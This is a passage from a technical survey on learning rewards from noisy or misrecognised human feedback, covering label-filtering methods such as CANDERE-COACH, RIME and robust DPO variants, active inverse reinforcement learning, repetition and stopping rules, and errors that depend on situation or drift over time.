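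A more serious problem is that correct labels look suspicious when they contain something the model hasn't yet learned. Suppose a driving system has learned that faster is better. It then receives 1,000 new comparisons, including 50 in which people prefer the slower option because pedestrians are nearby. If 20% of the labels are flipped, 190 of the 950 ordinary labels contradict the model, and so do the 40 correct labels about pedestrians. A filter that drops the 200 most surprising labels will remove about 35 of those 40 if all the contradictions are equally surprising. It will keep the ten flipped labels about pedestrians, because they agree with the model. Filtering therefore turns a 40 to 10 majority for driving slowly near pedestrians into a 10 to 5 majority for driving fast.

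### Filtering "right" and "wrong"

*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) adds a filter for evaluative feedback to Deep COACH, which makes an action more likely after a "right" and less likely after a "wrong". The filter uses a classifier that predicts the feedback for each state and action.

1. The classifier first learns from a small set of feedback without errors. In Cart Pole, one of the test environments, 25 to 40 labels were enough.
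2. The agent acts, receives noisy feedback at fixed intervals, and stores it.
3. At each training step, the classifier computes the loss for a batch of stored labels. If the noise rate is 30%, it keeps the 70% with the lowest loss.
4. It reverses some of the labels with the highest loss and adds them to the batch.
5. The policy and the classifier both learn from the filtered batch.

CANDERE-COACH learns a policy directly rather than inferring a reward function, so it is not inverse reinforcement learning. But its filter doesn't depend on learning a policy directly. Li and colleagues also added the filter to Deep TAMER, which learns to predict a person's feedback and picks the actions it expects the person to praise. This version worked well at 30% noise and much less well at 40%.

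The main tests used three simulated environments. In Cart Pole the agent balances a pole on a cart, in Door Key it finds a key and unlocks a door, and in Lunar Lander it lands a spacecraft. A scripted teacher labelled an action "right" if it matched a trained expert's, and the researchers then flipped labels at random. To make the comparison fair, they also gave Deep COACH some error-free feedback, either the same set or an equal amount from states it visited itself.

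With 30% of labels flipped, CANDERE-COACH beat both versions of Deep COACH in all three environments. In Lunar Lander, where a score of 200 counts as success, neither baseline reached 200. At 40%, CANDERE-COACH still did best, but it too fell short of 200 in Lunar Lander.

Without label reversal, the filter did worse there than the baselines, because the classifier was being trained on its own mistakes. Continuing to train the classifier helped in Cart Pole, where the share of correct labels in the filtered data rose to about 95% at 30% noise. When the classifier was frozen after its first 25 labels, that share stayed around 70%, no better than with no filter.

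In their tests, Li and colleagues assumed that the noise rate was known and equal for both labels. Most tests also used error-free initial labels. When they added errors to the initial labels, the method still worked at 10% and 20% noise but began to fail at 30%. With unlimited feedback, even plain Deep COACH eventually learned Cart Pole at 40% noise. The filter therefore mainly reduces the amount of feedback needed, and a short calibration session could supply the correct initial labels it requires.

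### Filtering preferences

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters preference comparisons and learns a reward function. It builds on PEBBLE, an algorithm that trains a reward model on comparisons while a robot practises using the model's rewards.

RIME doesn't need the noise rate. It drops a label if its loss exceeds a threshold that depends on the highest loss among the labels it trusted in the last update. If that highest loss was 0.1, for example, the basic threshold is 2.35, which corresponds to a label to which the model assigns a probability below 10%. RIME then adds a tolerance of one to three standard deviations, starting at the high end, because the robot keeps reaching new situations in which correct labels may have a high loss. It reverses a label only if the model assigns it a probability below 1 in 1,000.

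RIME doesn't need error-free labels to start with. Before any feedback arrives, PEBBLE encourages the robot to explore by rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states. RIME trains the reward model to predict this exploration reward, so that the model and the robot's value estimates don't start from random values when the comparisons begin.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six simulated robot tasks with a scripted teacher and random flips. At a 30% error rate, the results on four of them were:

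| Method | Walker (score) | Quadruped (score) | Press a button (success) | Hammer a nail (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, no correction | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Absolute-error loss (symmetric) | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Drop up to 30% of labels by loss | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Simply dropping the labels with the highest loss produced much of the improvement, and RIME's lead over that method on the quadruped was negligible. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points for RIME on the hammer task. On a fifth task, a running cheetah, RIME's average over all error rates was no better than PEBBLE's.

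Ablations show that a filter depends heavily on the reward model it starts from. On the walking task at 30% noise, PEBBLE scored 431, the filter without pre-training scored 457, and the pre-trained reward model without the filter scored 483. Combining the filter with the pre-trained model raised the score to 741.

More feedback also helped, but it only partly made up for the added noise. With 500 comparisons, RIME scored 909 on the walking task at 10% noise and 493 at 30%. Doubling the number of comparisons at 30% noise raised the score to 741.

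### Language models trained on flipped labels

Much of the recent work on flipped preferences concerns language models. Many of the proposed methods modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's implicit reward depends on how much training has raised its probability.

RW-DPO, introduced by Luo and colleagues, gives each comparison its own reliability between 0 and 1, which amounts to a separate flip rate for each label. At 1 the learner uses the label as given, at 0.5 it ignores the label, and at 0 it reverses the label. With so many unknowns, the learner could dismiss any label as unreliable, so a penalty keeps the reliability at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label strongly enough. *PLC-DPO* (2026) instead treats each pair as possibly correct, flipped or tied, and divides its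 training between these options.

Luo and colleagues trained a small language model on 19,852 comparisons, some with randomly flipped labels. Another AI model then judged its answers against those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two models' answers were equally good.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Label smoothing | Unbiased correction | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
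|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | | | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

The last two columns are very stable, but finding the flipped labels doesn't seem to explain it. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flips, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped labels. The flipped labels' share of PLC-DPO's corrections was no larger than their share of the data. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped. They may work mostly by limiting how much any surprising label can change the model, as the flip-rate likelihood does. In simulations where the flips affected only obvious choices, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and under 1% of the other labels.

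Noise levels in these studies are not always comparable. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of its training labels with random ones, and its reward model still scored 0.757 on a standard benchmark. With two possible labels, a random one is correct half the time, so randomising 50% of the labels flips about 25% of them.

### Learning which source to trust

A learner that knows where each label came from can estimate reliability for each source, which takes far fewer unknowns than doing so for each label. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give every annotator k a trust value α_k and model their choices as

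P(annotator k picks A) = σ(α_k Δr).

The learner fits the trust values together with the reward. A positive value means the annotator's labels agree with the reward, a value near zero means they carry little information, and a negative value means they are usually reversed. The learner can still use reversed labels, which a filter would discard. On four simulated robot tasks where some annotators systematically gave wrong answers, the method did better than PEBBLE and RIME.

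Reversing the reward and all the trust values at once leaves every probability unchanged. The grid device has the same mirror-image problem with "dog" and "cat". To resolve it here, the method assumes that most annotators are reliable. In artificial tests where this was true, it found the correct orientation about 99% of the time.

The same approach could in principle handle a microphone and a camera, but the formula fits recognisers poorly. Like the softmax teacher, it assumes that errors occur mostly when the gap is small, whereas misrecognition is closer to random flips. At a 20% flip rate, matching the first table would require a trust value of 0.57 for a gap of 1 and 0.23 for a gap of 6. A separate flip rate for each channel would fit better, as in an older model that Hosseini and colleagues also describe.

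### Errors by real people

The flips in these training experiments were all simulated, except in one test of RIME, and none came from a speech, gesture or brain-signal recogniser. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that errors that depend on the behaviour itself are much harder for a filter to detect than random flips.

In the test of RIME with real people, five students with no background in robotics gave 100 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts. The robot trained with RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE. This is encouraging for so few labels, but it is a single task, and some of the disagreements may have been differences of opinion about what makes a good backflip.

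If people see the choice a system has recorded for them and don't object, that is only weak evidence that the record is correct. Wu tested something similar with 50 people who compared chatbot answers. After some of the choices, Wu asked them to explain why they had picked an answer, but showed them the one they had rejected. Showing the two answers side by side would have made the swaps easier to spot, but the study didn't do this. The participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

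Human labels can also be wrong more often than any of these methods allow for. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) used a task's true reward to check human comparisons of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. In two datasets, 60% and 55% of the labels contradicted this reward. A learner that assumes an error rate below 50% will learn the opposite of what it should from such labels. Reversing every label would lower the error rates to 40% and 45%, but a designer would need the true reward to know to do this.

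## Choosing what to test, when to ask again and when to stop

Once a dataset is complete, a designer can only correct or discount its flipped labels. A device that is still collecting feedback can also choose what to do next, and some choices yield far more information from a noisy recogniser than others.

### Noise makes good questions more valuable

Suppose the grid device is in the centre and considers all 25 goals equally probable. A step east would be right for ten of them, but staying put would be right for only one. The expected information gain measures how much uncertainty about the goal a label removes on average, in bits. For a right-or-wrong label it is

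H(q) − H(ε), with q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

Here p is the probability that the move is right, q is the probability that the record will show "right", and H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event.

| Move from the centre | Gain with a perfect recogniser | Gain at 20% error |
|---|---|---|
| Step east (right for 10 goals) | 0.97 bits | 0.27 bits |
| Stay put (right for 1 goal) | 0.24 bits | 0.05 bits |

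When recognition is perfect, the step east is about four times as informative as staying put, and at 20% error it is about six times as informative. At that error rate, 86% of the "right" labels the device can expect if it stays put would be misreadings, so a "right" label would give it little information.

Noise also increases the number of random moves the device needs to tell goals apart. With perfect recognition, it would need about ten to separate the two neighbouring goals at the eastern edge, because a single discriminating signal would be enough. At 20% error it needs about 60, and at 30% about 145.

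### Asking where the hypotheses disagree

*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) introduced active inverse reinforcement learning. The learner picks a state and asks the person which action to take there.

1. It samples several hundred rewards from the posterior, so that probable rewards appear more often.
2. For each sampled reward, it computes the softmax probability of every action in every state.
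3. For each state and action, it sorts these probabilities into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram. The average over actions is the state's disagreement score.
4. It asks about the state with the highest score, adds the answer to the data and starts again.

If half the samples predict that the person will almost always go east from a certain cell, and the other half predict that they almost never will, the entropy for "east" is 1 bit. If every sample predicts east half the time, because east and north are equally good, the entropy is zero and the learner doesn't ask.

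On a 15-by-15 grid with one unknown goal, this learner needed about a third as many answers as random questioning to reach the same accuracy. On a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had an independent reward, it had no apparent advantage, because an answer about one cell gives no information about the others. The benefit of active questioning therefore depends on hypotheses that link different states, as a list of possible goals does.

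The learner could ask about any state at any time, but the grid device has to travel to a cell before asking about it. Lopes's slides describe a variant that uses the disagreement scores as a temporary reward and plans the route with the highest total.

### Unpredictable answers can be useless

A learner that looks for answers it can't predict may end up asking about noise. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) tested several criteria for choosing demonstrations on a six-by-six grid with an inescapable trap cell. All actions in the trap have the same value, so a softmax demonstrator picks among them at random. A 2023 method that favours unpredictable actions always asked for demonstrations from the trap and learned nothing from them.

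Another criterion picked the state with the most uncertain action values. It beat random questioning at first, then fell behind because it kept choosing states where no answer could reduce the uncertainty. Expected information gain did best on this grid and on a second one with random rewards. A whole demonstration helped more than a single answer, but less than the same number of actions from separately chosen states.

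A noisy recogniser can cause the same problem. If a loud fan in one corner makes every label there as likely to be wrong as right, H(q) is 1 bit, the highest possible value. But H(ε) is also 1 bit, so the gain is zero. A device that chose its queries by H(q) alone would keep asking for labels in that corner.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler flaw in the 2009 score, which can favour a state where the best action is already clear. Suppose there are two actions and the score sorts probabilities into ten bins. In one state, east is the best action in every sample, but its probability is spread evenly from 50% to 100% across the samples, which gives an entropy of 2.3 bits. In another, east has a probability of 45% in half the samples and 55% in the other half, which gives 1 bit. The learner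 asks about the first state, although no plausible answer would change what the machine does there.

In their alternative, the learner asks for the demonstration that reveals most about where its current policy might lose more than a set tolerance. They prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed, and call it the first guarantee of its kind for active inverse reinforcement learning with imperfect demonstrators. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already bounded the number of noisy answers needed to identify the right reward in a finite list. The 2025 guarantee instead concerns the quality of the resulting policy. It assumes that the learner knows how reliable the demonstrator is, and it has no separate term for misrecognition, so a designer would have to add the confusion matrix to both the likelihood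 and the calculation of the gain.

### Why heading for the likeliest goal fails

Choosing moves is harder when the device must also learn what the signals mean. Grizou and colleagues compared four strategies in simulations of up to 500 steps, using artificial signals of 30 numbers each:

| Strategy | How it picks a move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Heads for the most probable goal | Rarely identified the task |
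| Random | Moves at random | Fairly efficient on this grid |
| Task uncertainty | Seeks moves for which the goals predict different labels | Slower than the combined strategy |
| Task-and-signal uncertainty | Also considers what each label should sound like | Best |

They attribute the greedy strategy's failure to a lack of exploration. The device makes only moves that would be right if its favourite goal were the correct one, and it stays put once it gets there. Every further signal then means "right" if the favourite is correct and "wrong" if any other goal is. A device that knew what the signals meant could tell the difference, but this one keeps getting the same unfamiliar signal, which fits either meaning.

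Relying on task uncertainty alone can fail in the T-shaped world described earlier, because it keeps the device on the bar, where the signals fit both goals equally well.

The combined strategy takes 20 past signals and calculates how probable they would be after each possible move under each goal. The more these probabilities differ between goals, the larger the bonus for that move. The expected sound after a step left along the bar is the same under both goals, so the bonus is small. A step down the trunk is wrong under both goals, but the expected sound for "wrong" differs between them, so the device goes there next.

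Random movement did well because it includes both kinds of move, but Grizou and colleagues expect it to do worse in a complex maze. Every strategy headed straight for the goal after reaching the confidence threshold, so the comparison measures how well each one identifies the task.

### Asking the same question again

A device can also ask the person to repeat a word. With independent errors at a rate of 20%, repetition reduces the error like this:

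| Rule | Chance of a wrong result | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 20% | 1 |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 3 |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 5 |
| Repeat until one answer leads by two | 5.9% | 2.9 |

The last rule is almost as accurate as a majority of five but needs far fewer labels, because it stops when the first two agree. A fixed majority vote also ignores the margin, even though a 5–0 result puts the odds that the majority is right at 1,024 to 1 and a 3–2 result puts them at only 4 to 1.

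When only two tasks remain, repeating a discriminating question is as good as asking a new one, provided the errors are independent. With many tasks, repetition soon becomes less useful. In the 25-goal example, the first label for a step east gives 0.27 bits, a repeat gives 0.18 and another repeat gives 0.13. No number of repeats could bring the total above 0.97 of the 4.6 bits needed to identify the goal. After the first label, a step north would instead give 0.27 bits, because the label for the step east gives no information about how far north the goal is. Repetition is still sensible when it takes much less effort than a new question, for example when the next informative move is several cells away.

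Repeating a question helps less when the errors share a cause. Suppose the recogniser misreads 20% of labels, and half of these errors come from something that affects every repeat, such as the speaker's accent. Then 10% of questions produce the wrong label every time. A majority of five is wrong 11% of the time, compared with 5.8% if all errors were independent, and more repeats cannot bring the rate below 10%.

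The learner's confidence is distorted even more. After five identical labels, a learner that assumes independent errors puts the odds at 1,024 to 1, but the true odds are about 5 to 1. After ten, it puts them at more than a million to one, although the true odds have fallen to 2.8 to 1. Ordinary errors would probably have made at least one of the ten labels differ, so perfect agreement is a sign of a shared fault.

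Asking a different question is therefore a better check than repeating the same one, especially if the expected answer under the leading goal is the opposite word. Suppose background noise makes the recogniser output "right" every time. If the device tests five moves that are right under goal A and wrong under goal B, all five answers will support A. If it also tests moves that are wrong under A and right under B, the answers will support both goals, and the device won't settle on either.

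### When to stop

Suppose only two tasks remain, and the learner stops when one reaches 99% probability. If the assumed error rate is 10%, each label changes the odds by a factor of 9. A lead of two labels gives odds of 81 to 1, just short of 99%, and a lead of three gives 729 to 1. The learner therefore stops at a lead of three, where the calculated chance of error is about 0.1%.

If both tasks were equally probable at the start, the actual chance of stopping at the wrong one is

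1 / (1 + ((1 − ε)/ε)^k),

where k is the lead at which the learner stops and ε is the true error rate. If the true rate is 30%, a learner that stops at a lead of three is wrong 7.3% of the time, more than 50 times as often as it expects.

| Assumed error rate | Lead required | Wrong task, if true rate is 30% | Discriminating signals needed, if true rate is 30% | The same, if true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
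| 10% | 3 | 7.3% | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 6 | 0.6% | 14.8 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 12 | under 0.01% | 30 | 15 |

Assuming a 30% error rate when the true rate is 10% doubles the number of signals, but assuming 10% when the true rate is 30% makes the learner choose the wrong task about 12 times as often as it would with the correct rate. This is another reason to err on the high side, as the guarantees by Nowak and by Melo and Lopes both require.

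The right threshold also depends on how bad a mistake would be. With a known error rate of 20%, waiting for a lead of four instead of three cuts the chance of a wrong choice from 1.5% to 0.4%, but takes 1.8 more signals on average. The longer wait is worthwhile only if a wrong choice is at least as bad as having to collect 150 extra signals.

The learner can sometimes stop without identifying the task. If the remaining candidate rewards lead to nearly the same behaviour, they are the hardest to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference. The 2025 criterion by Bajgar and colleagues allows for this by accepting any action whose loss is below a set tolerance.

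### Judgements or guidance

Guidance can give the device more information than a judgement. Suppose the person says "north", "south", "east", "west" or "stay", picking at random when two moves are equally good. Suppose also that the recogniser misreads 20% of the words and is equally likely to confuse any two. In the centre of the grid, one word gives 0.75 bits, compared with 0.27 for the best right-or-wrong question at the same error rate. A larger vocabulary is usually harder to recognise, but guidance here still gives more information until the recogniser misreads about 44% of the words.

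It can be quicker for people too. In *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (2020), 20 people used two methods to teach a robot to mix a drink. Ten attempts took a median of 1,041 seconds when people could reject the robot's planned action or suggest another, and 1,668 seconds when they could only reject actions and rate them afterwards. The robot needed about five attempts to learn the task with either method.

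Some people also misunderstood what to rate, judging how well the arm moved instead of whether it had chosen the right action. One marked correct actions "bad" whenever the robot's first proposal had been wrong, and the robot had trouble learning. Everyone used a tablet, so the study doesn't show how misheard suggestions would affect the result. The robot carried out suggestions directly, which makes a misheard one riskier than a misheard rating.

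When several moves are equally good, judgements of whether an action is right are easier to analyse than answers naming the best action. From the centre, 16 of the 25 goals have two equally good first steps, so the answer "north" is not evidence against a goal for which east is also right. Melo and Lopes found that their strongest guarantee fails in such cases if the learner asks "Which action is best?" but holds if the learner asks "Is this action right?"

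A robot with several feedback channels can also choose which one to use. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes requesting the feedback with the largest worst-case information gain. When labels are noisy, the worst case is often a misreading that contradicts the reward function the learner correctly favours and leaves the learner less certain than before, so the average gain is usually a better guide.

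If people choose how to give feedback, their choice is also evidence about what they want. In an example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a person can either correct a robot's path near lava or switch the robot off. A learner that accounts for why the person chose one over the other can rule out more reward functions.

### Adding noise to six kinds of feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested how well different kinds of feedback withstand noise. They simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (scores for groups of similar states and actions) and comparisons between descriptions. They trained reward models on 10,000 examples of each kind, then added increasing amounts of noise.

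On two simulated robots, a running cheetah and a walker, rewards learned from descriptions stayed closest to the true reward as noise increased, while those learned from ratings and comparisons deteriorated more. Rewards learned from demonstrations were less sensitive to noise but matched the true reward less well to begin with. Moderate noise sometimes improved the robots' behaviour, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest this may be an effect similar to label smoothing.

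This ranking may not hold for misrecognised feedback. The noise in comparisons mostly reversed choices between nearly equal options, whereas a misheard word can reverse an obvious one. Noise of the same nominal strength also affected each type of feedback differently. For example, it shifted the score in a rating but altered the states and actions in a demonstration. The descriptions came from averages of the true reward, which a real person would find hard to provide.

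Combining all six types was not a reliable remedy. Averaging their reward models matched the best single type on the cheetah, but did no better than the average single type on the walker.

### Choosing the words and the list of tasks

More labels need more training examples. For this reason, Grizou and colleagues recommend keeping the number small for brain signals.

Which words the recogniser confuses also matters. With four equally common direction words and a 20% error rate, each word carries 0.96 bits if the errors spread evenly over the other three words. If the recogniser only ever confuses "east" with "west" and "north" with "south", each word carries 1.28 bits, because the learner can still be sure of the axis. For a robot that obeys each word immediately, this second pattern is worse, since going west instead of east is the worst possible response. The best vocabulary therefore depends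 on whether the machine infers a task from many words or acts on each one.

Adding tasks to the list of candidate tasks makes it more likely to include the right one, but can also add near-duplicates that are hard to tell apart. Melo and Lopes gave a learner 500 candidate rewards and an expert whose answers were right 90% of the time. The learner needed about ten answers in a driving simulation with 16,875 states, but about 20 in a maze with 900. They suggest that many of the maze rewards led to similar behaviour because each was zero almost everywhere. Merging tasks whose differences don't matter may therefore reduce the number of answers needed more than simplifying the environment would.

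### Ignoring or questioning doubtful signals

A device can also ignore low-confidence labels. The earlier recogniser has 95% confidence in half its labels and 65% in the rest, and discarding the less certain half lowers the average evidence per discriminating signal only from 1.42 to 1.33. A simple confidence cut-off is a reasonable compromise for a designer who doesn't trust the exact probabilities.

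A cut-off can bias the learner, however, if people say one word less clearly than the other. Suppose 40% of spoken "wrong"s fall below the cut-off, perhaps because people hesitate to criticise, but only 10% of "right"s do. An unclear signal then multiplies the odds that the person said "wrong" by 4. The learner can add "unclear" to the confusion matrix as a third label instead of ignoring these signals.

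A second task in the 2020 study let people express doubt too, through an "I don't know" button in the rating interface. The robot sorted objects by weight, which the participants could not see. In the second round, the median participant used the button 11.5 times for the choice of box, up from 5, and gave less advice about which box to choose. Neither change was statistically significant, and some people kept giving advice after realising they didn't know the rule.

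The robot in that task also questioned advice that contradicted its own experience, and offered an alternative. Only eight of the 20 participants accepted all of its objections. Six rejected more than 60% of them, and one complained, "I feel, you want to force your opinion on me". Participants said they wanted the robot to explain its reasons, so a device that asks again may get better answers if it says whether it misheard the advice or disagrees with it.

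## Errors that depend on the situation or change over time

Repeating the feedback can't correct errors that share a cause, and that cause may be present only in some places or on some days. A learner that assumes a single error rate can then become more certain of the wrong task with each new feedback signal.

### A loud motor near the wrong goal

Suppose the grid device has narrowed the goal down to A, the true goal, or B, a wrong one. Thick carpet around B makes the motor louder, so the recogniser records "wrong" as "right" 60% of the time there. The learner assumes a 20% error rate everywhere. The device makes 20 moves on the carpet, each right if the goal is B and wrong if it is A. The person says "wrong" every time, but the recogniser records about 12 "right"s and 8 "wrong"s.

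Each label changes the odds by a factor of 4, so a signal shifts the log-odds towards B by an average of 0.6 × 1.39 − 0.4 × 1.39 = 0.28 nats. Twenty signals add up to 5.5 nats, or odds of about 250 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal. After a hundred signals, the odds would be about a trillion to one.

If the true error rate on the moves tested is e, not the assumed ε, the earlier formula for the average evidence per discriminating signal becomes

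(1 − 2e) · ln((1 − ε)/ε)

As long as ε is below 50%, only e determines whether the signals favour the true goal. Random errors with a rate below 50% slow the learner down, but enough data will outweigh them. On the carpet, e is 60%, so more data push the learner further towards a wrong goal.

Testing the recogniser beforehand might not reveal the problem. If a fifth of the test signals came from the carpet, and the error rate was 60% there and 10% elsewhere, the overall rate would be 20%, which is what the learner assumes. A device that heads for the most likely goal would then spend more and more time on the carpet.

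Feedback on moves off the carpet can correct the device's error. There, a signal that distinguishes A, the true goal, from B favours A by an average of 1.11 nats, four times as much as such a signal on the carpet favours B. On average, the evidence therefore favours A if more than a fifth of these signals come from off the carpet.

Even B contradicts 8 of the 20 labels. A recogniser with a 20% error rate would make at least that many errors only about 3% of the time, so the assumed error rate may be wrong. A designer can look for this problem by checking how often the leading goal contradicts the labels in each part of the grid. But if the noise turned 80% of "wrong"s into "right"s, the record would look just as it would if B were the goal and the error rate were 20%, and the designer couldn't tell these two cases apart with any amount of data from the carpet.

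As with a decoder that misses most errors, the learner can solve the problem if it has a separate error rate for each word. If the recogniser gets 95% of spoken "right"s correct on the carpet, the original 20 labels favour A by about 68,000 to 1. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports a similar contrast in simulations of people with systematic biases. Wrongly assuming a softmax demonstrator damaged the inferred reward far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did.

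### Patterns that help and patterns that hurt

Reward models trained on preference comparisons face the same problem. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested RIME, the filter for suspect comparisons, on flips that follow a pattern. With 30% of labels flipped, the average scores over five runs were:

| Flipped comparisons | Walker | Half Cheetah | Quadruped |
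|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Those the reward model is least sure about | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Those with a large difference in joint torque | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| A mixture of the last two criteria | 338 | 403 | 130 |

Flipping the least certain comparisons cut the cheetah's score by more than half, but on the walker, random flips did more harm. The runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 177 for random flips on the walker. The paper suggests that a filter can sometimes learn the pattern in the errors, for example that labels about high-torque movements are suspect.

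The study also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. RIME came first in 6% of the cheetah tests, 37% of the walker tests and 44% of the quadruped tests. One of four methods would come first in 25% of tests by chance, so the filter seems to have helped on the walker and the quadruped.

Even a very high error rate can be tolerable if the errors follow certain patterns. In Cart Pole, a small vision-language model compared images of the pole and got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong. The agent trained on its labels scored −201, while one trained on labels with the same share flipped at random scored −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little damage. The errors in the carpet example are dangerous because they fall on exactly the moves that distinguish the two goals.

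Errors can also be correlated across people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who share the same conditions may lean the same way on certain kinds of prompt, and that a reward model will probably learn this shift. If the shift raises the share of people who prefer one style of answer from 60% to 70%, the fitted reward gap roughly doubles, from 0.41 to 0.85. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

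### Signals that drift

The size of an error-related potential depends on more than whether the person saw a mistake. According to *Errare machinale est*, the responses keep their shape but become smaller when the machine errs 40% or 50% of the time. They also tend to be smaller in people who only watch a device than in people who control it. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment in which demanding mental arithmetic weakened the responses, and another in which some participants became bored in the second half of the task and their responses shrank.

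As a simple model, suppose a fixed decoder gives each response a score. The scores for right and wrong actions form two bell curves of equal width, and a threshold halfway between them classifies 80% of each correctly. If the responses to wrong actions shrink enough to halve the gap between the curves, the decoder catches only 50% of wrong actions, while its false-alarm rate stays at 20%. If the gap shrinks by 65%, the decoder misses 60% of wrong actions, as the recogniser did on the carpet.

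A robot that makes many mistakes may therefore weaken the signal that should correct it, so that more of its mistakes go undetected and it repeats them. As it improves, the responses should grow again, but a larger share of the "wrong" labels will then be false because real mistakes are rarer.

Brain recordings also differ from day to day. In *Decoding real-world visual scenes from alpha and gamma band flicker evoked oscillations*, which decoded what people were looking at rather than their feedback, median accuracy was 93.4% within a session and 81.7% across days. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* is more relevant here because it used implanted electrodes to detect errors in cursor control. Its classifier needed recalibration at the start of each day.

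The evidence on ErrPs measured from the scalp is more encouraging. *Errare machinale est* cites two small studies in which decoders performed as well several months after calibration as they had at first. Some people and tasks may therefore not need daily recalibration, but assuming so without testing would be risky.

People also change how they speak after being misheard. They often repeat the word more slowly, more loudly or with exaggerated care, which a recogniser trained on relaxed speech may misread more often. If it misreads 20% of ordinary words but 40% of emphatic repeats, three misreadings in a row happen 3.2% of the time instead of 0.8%. A learner that assumes independent errors at the 20% rate would treat those three labels as evidence of 64 to 1 against the truth.

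Demonstrators may also still be learning the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses this case and notes that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumed a fixed policy. An algorithm that makes this assumption may treat a beginner's early errors as evidence of what the person wants.

### Updating the recogniser

A fixed recogniser becomes less accurate as signals drift, but its definitions of "right" and "wrong" still come from a labelled session. Updating the recogniser can keep it in line with the drift, but this requires some way to determine what the new signals mean.

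A few fresh labels are the safest source of information for adapting a decoder. In *Single-channel gamma burst dynamics and adaptive deep learning*, a decoder of movement-related brain signals was 71% accurate on a new session without adaptation, 78% after the overall distribution of the new signals was matched to the old one, and 81% after recalibration with ten labelled examples. More labels don't always help, though. *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects* describes an earlier ErrP decoder, initially trained on other people's data, whose accuracy stagnated as the researchers added labelled trials from the new user.

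Some corrections need no labels. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, a participant with implanted electrodes rested for 30 seconds each day, and the researchers reset the decoders so that the cursor stayed still during the rest. This corrects a shift in the baseline without guessing anything about the task.

Updating the recogniser with the learner's own beliefs is riskier. Suppose the recogniser was trained on 50 clear "right"s and 50 clear "wrong"s. The learner has wrongly settled on B, and the device makes 50 more moves towards it. The person says "wrong" each time, and the learner adds all 50 recordings to its examples of "right". Half of those examples now sound like "wrong", so even a perfectly clear "wrong" can multiply the odds that the person meant "wrong" by at most 2. After another 50 moves, the limit falls to 1.5,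 and the mistake becomes harder for the person to correct.

Preference learning offers a possible real example. SURF, one of the methods compared with RIME, uses its own reward model to label extra comparisons, and it often did worst of the four methods on the cheetah task. The study suggests that this labelling amplified the errors in the original labels.

A designer can reduce the risk by keeping the original labelled examples in the training set and adding new ones only from moves that would get the same label under every plausible goal. If the device is choosing between the two neighbouring goals at the eastern edge of the grid, 113 of the 125 moves qualify. These moves can reveal drift in the person's voice or brain signals whichever goal is correct, but not noise that occurs only on the other 12 moves.

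### Advice that is unreliable in some states

Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, let a robot's trust in advice vary by state. The method, LUNAA, is interactive reinforcement learning, so the robot also receives rewards from its environment. It looks at three cues:

- Consistency: if eight of the last ten pieces of advice in a state agree, the score is 0.6. If no more than half agree, it is zero.
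- Retrospective optimality: as in REPaIR, advice scores low if the best episode total seen with it is low.
- Behaviour: slow answers and a lot of facial movement count as signs of uncertainty.

LUNAA's trust in the advice is the lowest of the three scores. When trust is low, the robot is more likely to follow its own policy.

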